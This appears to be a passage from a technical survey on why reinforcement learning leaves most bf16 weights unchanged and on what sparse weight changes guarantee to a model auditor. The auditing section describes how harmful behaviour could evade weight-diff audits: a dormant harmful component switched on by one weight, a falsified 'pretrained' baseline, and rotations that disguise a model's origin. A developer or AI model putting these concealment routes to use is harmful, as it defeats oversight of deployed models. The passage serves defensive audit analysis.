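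In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) took a case where edits at a behaviour's supposed location worked well, and searched for the best possible edits at random locations. These could be as effective as retraining the whole model for the desired behaviour. A successful edit is therefore little or no evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. This objection applies less to grafts, because they copy changes that fine-tuning made instead of designing new ones, but the search over masks restores some of the freedom to find edits that work.

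Localisation can still help choose what to train. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) reports that, on Mistral-7B, selecting the parts predicted to matter after fine-tuning worked better than selecting those that matter in the current model. Selecting whole components also worked better than selecting single neurons.

None of these studies has an independent record of where the knowledge is stored, and checking one localisation method against another only shows whether the two agree. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from models, avoids this problem by fixing which weights will store the knowledge before the model sees the data. Researchers could therefore measure how accurately a mask search finds those weights. For ordinary fine-tuned models, grafting supports the claim that a few thousand of the weight changes can be enough for a classification task, at least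 after some kinds of training. It doesn't establish that the skill is located in those weights, because other changes in the same model may also be enough.

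## Reinforcement learning that leaves most stored weights unchanged

Ordinary full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so grafting has to search for the changes that matter. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, often leaves most stored weights exactly as they were, even with no mask or penalty to hold them in place. During this training, the model usually generates several answers to a prompt. A program or another model scores them, and gradient steps make the high-scoring answers more likely.

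Mukherjee and colleagues drew attention to this pattern in May 2025. They compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms, and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, the figure was only 6% to 15%. The table gives some of their results:

| Algorithm | Model after training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Eurus, 7B | 96.0% |
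| DPO | Tülu 3, 70B | 95.2% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| DPO | Tülu 3, 8B | 81.4% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral, 7B | 80.8% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2, 7B | 77.0% |
| ORPO | Mistral, 7B | 76.9% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-Math, 7B | 68.5% |

PPO, GRPO and PRIME score answers that the model generates during training. DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from a fixed collection of good and bad answers, so they are not reinforcement learning in the narrow sense.

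The type of training alone doesn't determine how sparse the update will be. A second ORPO model in the same study kept only 53.2% of its weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues later measured 46.5% for one reinforcement learning model and 60.4% for one supervised model.

Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and only the normalization layers stayed almost untouched. The updates had between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum rank, so they could not be written as a low-rank LoRA update. Scattered changes to a fifth of a matrix would normally have full rank, since even a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with nonzero entries only along its diagonal has full rank, at a density of 0.02%.

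### Retraining the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. For both DPO and PRIME, they made a mask of all the weights that had changed, went back to the starting model, and trained it again on the same data with every weight outside the mask frozen.

The retrained models scored slightly higher than the originals, 41.9 against 40.3 on average for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. They also ended up with almost the same weights. Within a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and all of them matched within 0.0001. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that training only this subnetwork generally reproduces both the weights and the scores of the fully trained model.

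However, much of that agreement is automatic, because weights outside the mask keep their starting values in both models. If the DPO run changed about 19% of the weights, as in the published 8B model, a 6% mismatch means that about a third of the weights in the mask ended up with different values. The match at the looser tolerance of 0.0001 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the untrained model's weights would have matched at that tolerance.

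### Do separate runs change the same weights?

If the changed weights are special, separate runs from the same starting model should find many of the same ones. Mukherjee and colleagues measured what share of one run's changed weights another run had changed too. Where the two runs had different densities, there are two figures, one for each run:

| What differed between the runs | Expected by chance | Measured |
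|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7% | 60.5% |
| Training data | 14.6% and 36.7% | 26.7% and 67.1% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 23.0% and 12.9% | 59.1% and 33.2% |

The overlap was well above chance in every case but far from complete. Two runs can also move the same weight in opposite directions. In Wu and colleagues' merging experiments, this happened to about half the weights that had changed in both models.

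The chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change, and this assumption turns out to matter a great deal.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause of the sparsity is training data that is close to what the model already produces. If the model already gives a training answer a high probability, learning from that answer should require little change. They compared models trained on data of both kinds:

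| Training | Data close to the model's outputs | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the model's own selected answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| The same, repeated over several rounds | Yes | 69.4% |
| DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, after supervised training on similar data | Yes | 81.4% |
| Supervised, on Llama 3.1 8B | No | 6.8% |
| DPO on Llama 3.1 8B | No | 6.8% |
| DPO on Zephyr 7B | No | 7.7% |

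The first two rows show that supervised training can also be sparse. More obvious explanations for the sparsity fit the evidence poorly. Many algorithms include a KL penalty, which discourages the model's output probabilities from moving far from those of a reference model. But removing both this penalty and gradient clipping from a GRPO run only lowered the share of unchanged weights from 69.8% to 68.8%. An earlier round of supervised training isn't necessary either, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero didn't have one.

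*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains why training a model on its own outputs keeps it close to where it started. At each step, the model samples answers that are already likely under its current weights, and training shifts probability from the low-scoring answers to the high-scoring ones. The target is therefore always a reweighted version of the model's current behaviour. Supervised training, by contrast, can pull the model toward text that it would hardly ever have written. The paper also found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised training when both performed similarly on the new task, and that the amount of forgetting depended on how far the output probabilities had moved.

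But a model could also stay close in behaviour by moving every weight a very short way, so staying close does not require leaving most weights exactly where they were. Mukherjee and colleagues also did not control for the learning rate. Their comparisons rely partly on published models from different developers, and they did not test whether the sparse runs had taken smaller steps.

### How bf16 hides small changes

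All the models in Mukherjee and colleagues' study store their weights in bf16. This format has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, as between the neighbouring values 0.02002 and 0.02014.

Suppose a weight is stored as 0.02002, the next storable value is 0.02014, and a training step raises the weight by 0.000003. The result rounds back to 0.02002. The weight rounds up only after it passes the midpoint, about 0.00006 away, which takes about 20 such steps in the same direction. Near 0.0005, storable values are only 0.000004 apart, so a single step is enough to change the stored value.

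Most training programs preserve small steps by keeping a more precise 32-bit copy of every weight. They add each step to that copy and round the result to bf16 whenever the model runs, so the 20 steps add up and the bf16 value eventually changes. If the program keeps only bf16 weights, each of those steps is immediately rounded away.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect at every step of training. They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, using GRPO and a learning rate of 0.000003. About 99% of the gradient entries were nonzero, which means training computed a change for nearly every weight. Yet after rounding to bf16, about 99% of the weights were the same from one step to the next.

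Adam, the optimizer they used, usually moves a weight by about the learning rate or less, whatever the size of the weight's gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that, with Adam's default settings, a step can never exceed ten times the learning rate. A typical step of 0.000003 normally changes a weight's stored value immediately only if the weight is smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude, and 95% to 98% of the weights in the five models were larger than that.

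The learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps of training. The share of unchanged weights fell to its lowest point at about step 20, as the rounding explanation predicts, then recovered and stayed steady. Learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so reinforcement learning tends to use rates at which rounding hides the weight changes from most single steps.

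These figures compare nearby points in one run, so they don't directly measure the fraction of weights changed over the whole run. If a different 1% of the weights changed at every step, 400 steps could change nearly all of them. In practice the changes accumulated slowly, and more than 97% of the weights were still the same after 32 steps.

In 32-bit storage, the gap between neighboring values near 0.02 is about 0.000000002, so a step of 0.000003 changes the stored weight. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity mostly vanishes when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. Miahi and Belilovsky cite this result as support for the rounding explanation, as does a third group, led by Zhu. Training in 32-bit did not improve performance, which suggests that the additional stored changes contributed little to the task.

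Rounding also casts doubt on what the retraining experiment showed. A weight whose bf16 value never changes during training affects the model's outputs no differently than a frozen one, and this was true of about 72% of the weights in the PRIME run. Freezing them should therefore make little difference, so the near-reproduction of the original model doesn't show that the remaining weights are especially suited to learning. Rounding could also explain why the normalization layers didn't change. Their weights are often close to 1, where a weight would need more than 600 steps of 0.000003 in one direction to reach a new stored value.

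The sparsity is still real for anyone running the model in bf16, because the model computes with the stored bf16 values. Miahi and Belilovsky's PULSE system uses this sparsity to send only the changed values from the training machines to the machines that generate answers. For a model with 7 billion weights, this cuts each transfer from 14 GB to about 140 MB, and the copies are bit-for-bit identical to the original.

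### A corrected count

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee's team used to count unchanged weights misses real changes in small weights. For example, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 is counted as unchanged, although the change is about 134 times the gap between neighbouring bf16 values near 0.000001. Zhu and colleagues count a weight as unchanged only if its bf16 value is exactly the same.

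By this count, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. The gap between the two kinds of training is still wide, but the reinforcement learning figures are often much lower than before. Two published models appear both in this study and in Wu and colleagues' study, which used the fixed tolerance:

| Model | Unchanged, tolerance of 0.00001 | Unchanged, exact comparison |
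|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Mukherjee and colleagues had reported something similar in an appendix. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 80.8% to 52.5% for their PPO model and from 96.0% to 71.8% for the sparsest KTO model. The share hardly changed for DeepSeek-Math.

The two lowest shares of unchanged weights in Zhu and colleagues' count, 38.4% and 36.3%, come from models trained for unusually long on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. Long training doesn't always lower the share this far. In Mukherjee and colleagues' PRIME run it levelled off at around 80%, and in DeepSeek-R1-Zero it was still 86% after more than 8,000 steps.

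Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. This is strong evidence that training had been updating the unchanged weights, but by amounts too small to alter their stored values.

### Where the visible changes fall

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They argue that reinforcement learning consistently tends to update certain parts of a pretrained model, and that bf16 only makes this tendency visible.

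Their first piece of evidence is the overlap in changed weights among five models that different developers trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, using different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, the Jaccard similarity of the changed positions (the number two runs share divided by the number changed in either) was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The chance figure is high because each run changed about 60% of that matrix. Measured the same way as the earlier overlap figures, about 73% of one run's changed weights had also changed in another, compared with 60% expected by chance.

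The changes also formed stripes. Some rows of the query, key and value matrices changed much more than others, as did some columns of the attention output matrix. In a separate run, the same stripes were visible after 240 steps and persisted as more weights changed.

Neither result distinguishes a learning preference from rounding, because every run starts with the same small weights. Suppose half the weights are small, and a run has a 60% chance of changing each one's stored value. The other half are larger, and the chance for each is 10%. Each run then changes 35% of the weights. If two runs have nothing else in common, 18.5% of all the weights will change in both, which is about 53% of the weights each run changes. The usual chance formula, which ignores the sizes of the weights, predicts 35%. Stripes could appear for the same reason if some rows have smaller weights than others.

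Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than chance would predict. Principal weights, which LIFT trains in supervised fine-tuning and which have large entries in a simplified version of the weight matrix, changed less often. Many of the principal weights that did change were small, and when Zhu and colleagues left those out, the overlap between principal and changed weights dropped further. These results fit their theory, but rounding would also produce them. Comparing principal weights with other weights of the same size would help to separate the two explanations.

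### The rotation experiment

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the overlap depends on how a pretrained model's weights are arranged. They altered the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. This is possible because an attention layer multiplies its value matrix by its output matrix, so a rotation of one can cancel a matching rotation of the other.

For example, suppose a layer turns its input x into two numbers using the weights (1, 0), then multiplies them by the output weights (1, 0) and adds the results. The output is x. Rotating both pairs of weights by 45 degrees changes each pair to (0.71, 0.71). The output is now 0.5x + 0.5x, which is still x, but all four weights have changed.

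After rewriting the layers, Zhu and colleagues trained the model and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an unmodified run. The overlap fell to the level expected by chance in the two rewritten layers but stayed high in all the others. The preference for particular positions therefore comes from how the pretrained weights encode the layer's function, not from the function itself or the task.

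Zhu and colleagues take this as strong causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the updates. The experiment shows that the starting weights matter, but a rotation also changes the size of each weight, as it does in the small case. A weight that was small enough to show a change before the rotation may be too large to show one afterwards, so rotating the layers would destroy the overlap even if rounding and weight size produced all of it.

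In one of the two layers, Zhu and colleagues also shuffled the attention heads, which moved whole blocks of weights to new positions. Comparing weights by position would show less overlap in that layer even if training kept changing the same weights. They applied only the rotation to the other layer, so its result is easier to interpret.

### Training with principal weights frozen

Zhu and colleagues ran a test that depends less on counting stored changes. They trained the same 1.5-billion-weight model with several masks, each fixed before training. The table gives the average score on four sets of mathematics problems after 320 and 500 steps. The shares refer to the model's linear layers.

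| Weights trained | Share | 320 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst score both times, while training the small or non-principal ones came within 0.2 points of full training after 500 steps. Comparing principal with non-principal weights is fairest, because each mask covers half the weights. Training with the principal mask also moved the model's output probabilities away from those of the starting model more slowly.

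The lead over random selection is less convincing. At 500 steps, the mask of small or non-principal weights scored 1.5 points higher than a random mask of the same size, but almost all of this difference came from one test, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On two of the other three tests, the random mask scored the same or slightly higher. The masks also let a much larger share of the weights change than most sparse fine-tuning does, so even the worst-performing mask leaves hundreds of millions of weights trainable.

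Zhu and colleagues also tested the theory with PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the strongest patterns in each weight matrix. Starting there is promising in supervised training, but in their reinforcement learning runs, PiSSA had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at the higher learning rates. This also suggests that reinforcement learning works poorly when it makes large changes to the strongest patterns. However, PiSSA's trained matrices start out larger than LoRA's, so the same learning rate may have moved the model further.

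### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues explain their results with three successive influences on an update, which they call gates. The first limits how far each step can go, the second affects where it goes, and the third determines which changes are large enough to appear in bf16. They prove some parts of this explanation and conjecture others.

The first gate is a limit on how much a training step changes the model's output probabilities. Many algorithms impose one through a KL penalty, and others through clipping, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability too much at once. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small enough step has a small KL divergence. They then turn this into a limit on the weights. If the divergence is at most K, and μ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs in any direction the update can take, then the length of the update Δ is at most approximately

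‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

This guarantee holds, but it is weaker when μ is small. With K = 0.0001 and μ = 0.01, the update can be no longer than 0.14. With μ = 0.000001, the limit rises to 14. A model with billions of weights probably has many directions that hardly affect its outputs, and the bound allows very large changes in those directions.

For the second gate, Zhu and colleagues use standard theorems about matrices. If a matrix changes slightly, the strengths of its main patterns can't change much, and the patterns can't rotate far unless two of them have nearly equal strength. The small matrix in the LIFT example had patterns of strength 4 and 3. After a change of size 0.01, those strengths would stay within 0.01 of their original values, and the strongest pattern could rotate by at most slightly more than half a degree.

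Measurements support this. Reinforcement learning left the strengths of the main patterns almost unchanged in several models and rotated the patterns much less than supervised training did. For one 14-billion-weight model, Zhu and colleagues compared two versions with similar mathematics scores, so the difference doesn't simply reflect how much each had learned.

However, the theorems hold for any small change, whatever produced it, so they don't prove that reinforcement learning avoids principal weights or concentrates its changes in particular rows. Zhu and colleagues argue that a limited update will naturally lie mostly in directions to which the outputs are less sensitive, but this is a hypothesis. It is also a hypothesis that principal weights correspond to the sensitive directions. They use these weights as a stand-in because measuring sensitivity directly would take too much computation.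 The proofs also cover only single steps, and thousands of small steps can add up to a large change.

The third gate is rounding, which follows directly from the number format. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the only cause of sparsity, because their training program adds up the steps in 32 bits. If every step moved a weight in the same direction, even tiny steps would eventually change the stored weight.

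That argument also assumes that the steps don't cancel out. Take a weight near 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.000001. If every step has the same direction, about 60 steps are enough to change the stored value. If the directions are random, the typical distance from the start after 3,000 steps is 0.000001 × √3,000, or about 0.000055, which is still short of the midpoint between adjacent stored values. Many weights of this size would therefore remain unchanged even though training did not favor any direction.

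### The Fisher account

A different explanation came in September 2026 from Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes two of the researchers behind the original finding. They use the Fisher information, which measures how strongly each weight affects the model's output probabilities. For a weight with Fisher score Fᵢ, they prove that the expected gradient gᵢ satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ S √Fᵢ

Here S measures the strength of the learning signal. In reinforcement learning, it is the typical spread of the rewards among answers to the same prompt. If half the answers are right and earn 1 point while the rest earn 0, S is 0.5. In that case, a weight with a Fisher score of 0.0004 has an expected gradient of at most 0.01, and a weight with a score of 4 has one of at most 1. If all the answers earn the same reward, S is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Similar bounds hold for supervised training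 and for distillation, where a model learns from a teacher model, but S can be much larger when the training text is far from what the model would write.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest why so many weights have low scores. Before choosing the next token, a model gives every candidate a number, called a logit, and only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. For example, "tea" and "coffee" are both likely after "She drank a cup of", and a weight that raises both logits equally doesn't affect the choice between them. The Fisher score at that point in the text is the variance of a weight's effects on the logits, with each candidate counted in proportion to its probability.

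They tested this by comparing the average variance under the model's own probabilities with the variance when every token in the vocabulary counts equally. The first was 16% of the second before training and 4% after 1,000 steps, so a weight's effects do vary less among the tokens the model is likely to choose. But part of the difference is due to the model's confidence. If one token has a probability of 98%, the variance will usually be small even if the few plausible alternatives respond very differently.

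Small gradients, and so a low Fisher score, don't by themselves explain why a weight would stay unchanged, because the size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accumulated changes also depend on noise, the optimizer and the learning rate. They also cite later work by Mukherjee and others in which the choice of optimizer strongly affected the sparsity.

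Rounding of stored values can't explain why high-Fisher masks did so much better than random ones in their experiment, because they kept the weights in 32 bits. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 22.7% on 500 mathematics problems before training and 56.4% after full training. With only a fixed share of the weights free to change, it scored:

| Weights trained | Highest Fisher scores | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7% | 23.2% |
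| 0.1% | 51.4% | 23.9% |
| 1% | 55.0% | 31.1% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 47.6% |

The set of high-scoring weights was also fairly stable. Between 71% and 78% of the weights in the top group before training were still in it at later checkpoints, up to 1,000 steps. This helps explain why a mask chosen at the start kept working.

Every run used a learning rate of 0.0000005, which suits full training but is much lower than random masks usually need. The results therefore show that high-Fisher weights learn quickly at this rate, but not that random weights lack the capacity to learn.

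### Rounding, preference and the remaining dispute

Strong evidence indicates that rounding produces most of the exact zeros. Nearly all the gradients are nonzero, the sparsity mostly vanishes in 32-bit training, and raising the learning rate in bf16 training removes much of it. An unchanged stored weight is therefore weak evidence that the weight was irrelevant to training. It may have moved slightly and been rounded back to its old value, or moved back and forth without getting far.

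There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised training does. It disturbs the main patterns of the weight matrices less, and the output probabilities stay closer to the original model's. Zhang and colleagues found, with 32-bit weights, that large gradients concentrate in a fairly stable set of weights. Training on the model's own outputs is a plausible cause of the smaller change, but separating its effect from that of a low learning rate would require runs that vary one while holding the other fixed.

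It is still unknown whether reinforcement learning tends to change weights at particular positions for reasons other than the weights' size. The overlap between runs, the stripes and the rotation result are all compatible with such a tendency being built into the pretrained model, but small weights and bf16 could produce at least part of each. Repeating the overlap measurements on 32-bit weights, with groups of equal size, would show how much of the overlap remains.

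The two theories also seem to involve different weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning works mainly by moving weights in directions that the outputs are not very sensitive to, while Zhang and colleagues find that the most sensitive weights have the largest gradients and can support nearly all the learning on their own. Both could be right, because the weights whose stored values change needn't be the ones whose changes matter most. A small weight can cross a rounding boundary without affecting the answer much, and a sensitive weight may need to move only slightly. Zhu and colleagues also measure sensitivity indirectly, through principal weights, which may not be the weights with the highest Fisher scores. Identifying both groups of weights in the same model, then grafting each group's changes separately, would test this more directly than counting how many weights moved.

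## What a sparse change guarantees to an auditor, and what it does not

Suppose a developer gives an auditor a pretrained model with 7 billion weights, stored in bf16, and a difference file that changes 35 million of them (0.5%). The developer says the change teaches the model to summarize medical notes. The auditor has to find out whether the change does anything else.

### What the auditor can check exactly

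The auditor can establish three facts without running the model:

1. Which weights changed. The file lists every position, so the auditor can count the changes in each matrix and check that they all fall inside an agreed mask.
2. That all the other weights are identical, bit for bit. The auditor applies the file to the pretrained model and compares the result with the model that the developer actually uses.
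3. That undoing the file restores the original.

Rounding can make the third check fail. In a number format with three significant digits, adding 0.0123 to a weight of 0.996 gives 1.0083, which is stored as 1.01. Subtracting 0.0123 then gives 0.9977, which is stored as 0.998 instead of the original 0.996. Storing the old value alongside the new one avoids this problem, as does keeping a copy of the pretrained model.

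A file covering all 7 billion weights would also list every change and allow the auditor to undo it. Sparsity adds only the guarantee about the 99.5% of weights left unchanged. None of the checks covers the program that runs the model or the instructions that program places before a user's text, and either can alter the model's behaviour without changing a weight.

### If the pretrained model is untrusted

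All three checks compare the new model with the pretrained one, so they can't reveal a problem the pretrained model already had. Suppose part of the pretrained model computes g·h(x), where h produces a harmful reply whenever a certain phrase appears, and g is a single weight set to 0. The file changes g to 1. The auditor sees one number among 35 million go from 0 to 1, but everything that makes the reply harmful is in h, which the file doesn't include.

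The list of changes is still complete in this case, but it omits the harmful part, h, which someone had already put in the model. The bit-for-bit comparison confirms only that h has not changed. Undoing the listed changes sets g back to 0 and stops the harmful reply, but h remains in the model, where another small change could switch it on.

A developer could also fine-tune every weight first, call the result "pretrained", and then add a sparse change. To rule this out, the auditor needs a copy of the pretrained model from an independent source. Without one, the checks show only that two models from the same developer differ in 35 million weights.

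### From few changes to easy auditing

The hope that sparse changes are easier to understand rests on four premises:

1. The list of changes is short enough to examine.
2. An auditor can find out what each changed weight does.
3. The effects of the single changes add up to the effect of the whole file.
4. Anything the auditor misses is minor, because so little has changed.

A full-time auditor who spent one minute on each of the 35 million changed weights would need nearly 300 years to check the list. The new values alone take up 70 MB, whereas Morris and colleagues improved a model's arithmetic by training 13 numbers that took up 26 bytes. If the developer was free to choose the mask, the choice of positions can carry up to another 40 MB of information.

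Software could interpret a sparse change for an auditor if individual weights had identifiable meanings. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether they do in small models. They set one weight to zero, noted where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs to pick out those places. For one weight, the best program picked out the words "import" and "from" in computer code. A program passed if restoring the weight only at the places it picked recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The program also had to meet both thresholds reliably on new text.

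In two models trained to have mostly zero weights, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had such a description. In two ordinary dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. The auditor's model is dense, and at those rates more than 34 million of the file's 35 million changed weights would have no description. The rates may differ in larger models, and the test probably misses some meanings, because its programs can refer only to nearby words. But an auditor can learn from a description that passes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Weights with very small effects were also harder to describe reliably, and most of the changes in the file probably have very small effects.

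*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* found that removing the few parts that made up a sparse model's circuit severely impaired its performance on the task, so those parts were necessary as well as sufficient. However, the auditor's model is still dense after a sparse change.

Even if each change had a clear description, those descriptions might not explain what the changes do together. Suppose part of the network computes a·b·x, with a = b = 0 in the pretrained model. Changing only one of these weights to 1 does nothing, but changing both adds x to the output. An auditor who tested each change separately on the pretrained model would call both harmless. There are about 612 trillion pairs to test, and some effects may appear only when three or more changes are combined.

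### One weight can ruin a model

Changing a small number of weights can have a large effect on a model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model could no longer write coherent text.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
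| 7,000 other very large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.1 |

The super weight sits in an early feed-forward layer, where it multiplies an already large signal. This produces an enormous value that later layers pass along almost unchanged and that lowers the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous value by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

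Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by zeroing one to six weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models they zeroed the two largest weights and saw no effect. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the phenomenon isn't universal, because Yu's team finds super weights by looking for spikes in the signals, and the one in Llama-7B isn't the largest weight. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, did look for spikes, in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Removing the candidate weights broke only one of the models tested, Qwen3-MoE.

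Ruining a model is much easier than adding a specific hidden behaviour, and any ordinary test would expose the damage. The super weight therefore shows that limiting the number of changed weights does not limit the size of the effect, but it does not show that a single weight can store a subtle behaviour. A single weight could still switch on a subtle behaviour that the model already contains, as the weight g does.

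A limit based on Fisher scores would be better than a count of changed weights, since it accounts for how far each weight moved and how sensitive the outputs are to it. But the Fisher score is an average over inputs. If a change shifts the output by a KL divergence of 5 on one prompt in a million and has no effect on the others, the average is 0.000005, which an auditor could easily dismiss as noise.

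An auditor also cannot watch only the weights a model depends on most, because the model may learn better through others. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, a small open model, and its accuracy on school science questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. They used the same learning rate for both, although their analysis implies that the large weights need smaller steps. The random result also comes from only one run.

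### Sparse or low-rank: which is easier to read?

One matrix in the auditor's model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million entries. At 0.5% density, about 84,000 of them change, or about 20 per row. If the changes fall at random, the chance that a given row has none is about one in 800 million. If their values are also unrelated, the difference matrix will almost certainly have full rank or very close to it. Packing the same number of changes into 21 rows would limit the rank to 21, so a sparse change can be low-rank, but only if its entries are concentrated.

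A rank-one change has the opposite profile. It alters all 16.8 million entries, but 8,192 numbers describe it completely: a list v of 4,096 numbers for the input side and a list u for the output side. For an input x, the changed matrix computes

W′x = Wx + u(v·x)

The change measures how much of the direction v is present in the input and adds that much of the direction u to the output.

Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, prove that the two kinds of simplicity usually exclude each other. They define two quantities for a matrix M. The first, μ(M), is small when the nonzero entries are spread thinly over the rows and columns. The second, ξ(M), is small when the directions that M reads and writes are spread over many coordinates. For every nonzero matrix,

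μ(M) · ξ(M) ≥ 1

so the two can't both be small. A matrix with a single nonzero entry is sparse and has rank one, but it reads one coordinate and writes one coordinate, so its ξ is as large as possible.

| Change to one matrix | Scattered, 0.5% density | Rank one |
|---|---|---|
| Entries changed | about 84,000 | 16.8 million |
| Numbers that describe it | 84,000 values and their positions | 8,192 |
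| Independent input directions with no effect | few or none | 4,095 of 4,096 |
| Weights that stay the same | 99.5% | none |

The sparse file makes it easier to check whether a particular weight has changed, but the rank-one description is far better for finding which inputs set off the change. The auditor can run a million sentences through the model, compute v·x at each word, and read the passages where it is largest. Wherever v·x is zero, the change has no effect on this matrix's output.

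A fairer comparison uses changes with similar numbers of trained values. A rank-10 change has 81,920, close to the sparse total, and still has no effect on inputs along 4,086 independent directions. But a direction may not match any concept a person would recognize, and a model with hundreds of changed matrices has hundreds of directions along which the changes do have an effect, and these effects can combine from layer to layer.

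### The same change in rotated coordinates

Sparsity also depends on the coordinates in which a network happens to store its signals. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes a running list of numbers from layer to layer. Each layer reads the list and adds to it. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that it is possible to rotate this list by any orthogonal matrix Q without changing the model's output, as long as every matrix that reads or writes the list rotates to match. (The normalization layers need a small rewrite first.) A matrix W that reads the list becomes QᵀW, so a change δ to that matrix becomes Qᵀδ. With only two coordinates, a rotation could look like this:

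```
     Qᵀ              δ              Qᵀδ

 0.8   0.6        0.5   0         0.4   0
−0.6   0.8    ×    0    0    =   −0.3   0
```

The rotation has turned one changed weight into two. With 4,096 coordinates and a typical rotation, one changed weight becomes a column of 4,096 changes, each about 1/64 of the original size. The scattered change has about 20 entries in every column, so after the rotation it covers practically the whole matrix. The two fine-tuned models give the same answers to every prompt, apart from rounding, but the share of changed weights in this matrix is 0.5% in one and nearly 100% in the other. The rotation doesn't alter the rank of the change, which is an advantage of low-rank descriptions.

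This also works in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a trained model with 200 million weights, and its loss barely changed. But they also found that trained models favour certain coordinates, in which the signals reach unusually large values. They provisionally attribute this to the Adam optimizer, which scales the step for each weight separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports this explanation with a small model that was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and had no favoured coordinates. The favoured coordinates thus seem to be a side effect of training, so they give little reason to expect each weight to correspond to a concept.

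Even a super weight's importance may depend on the coordinates in which the weights are written. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotated Llama 2 models, which removed the extreme values from their signals without changing the output. A rotation of this kind would spread a super weight over 4,096 entries, and zeroing any one of them would probably do little. The model would still depend on the same direction, but testing weights one at a time would not reveal it.

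An auditor with a trusted pretrained model can require the fine-tuned model to use the same coordinates. Without a trusted model to compare against, rotating a model's weights can disguise where it came from. Subtracting a public model from a rotated copy of it would show nearly every weight as changed. According to *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), such rotations can generally go undetected in tests of whether two models are related, although one of the tests it proposes still works.

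### Whole neurons, heads and layers

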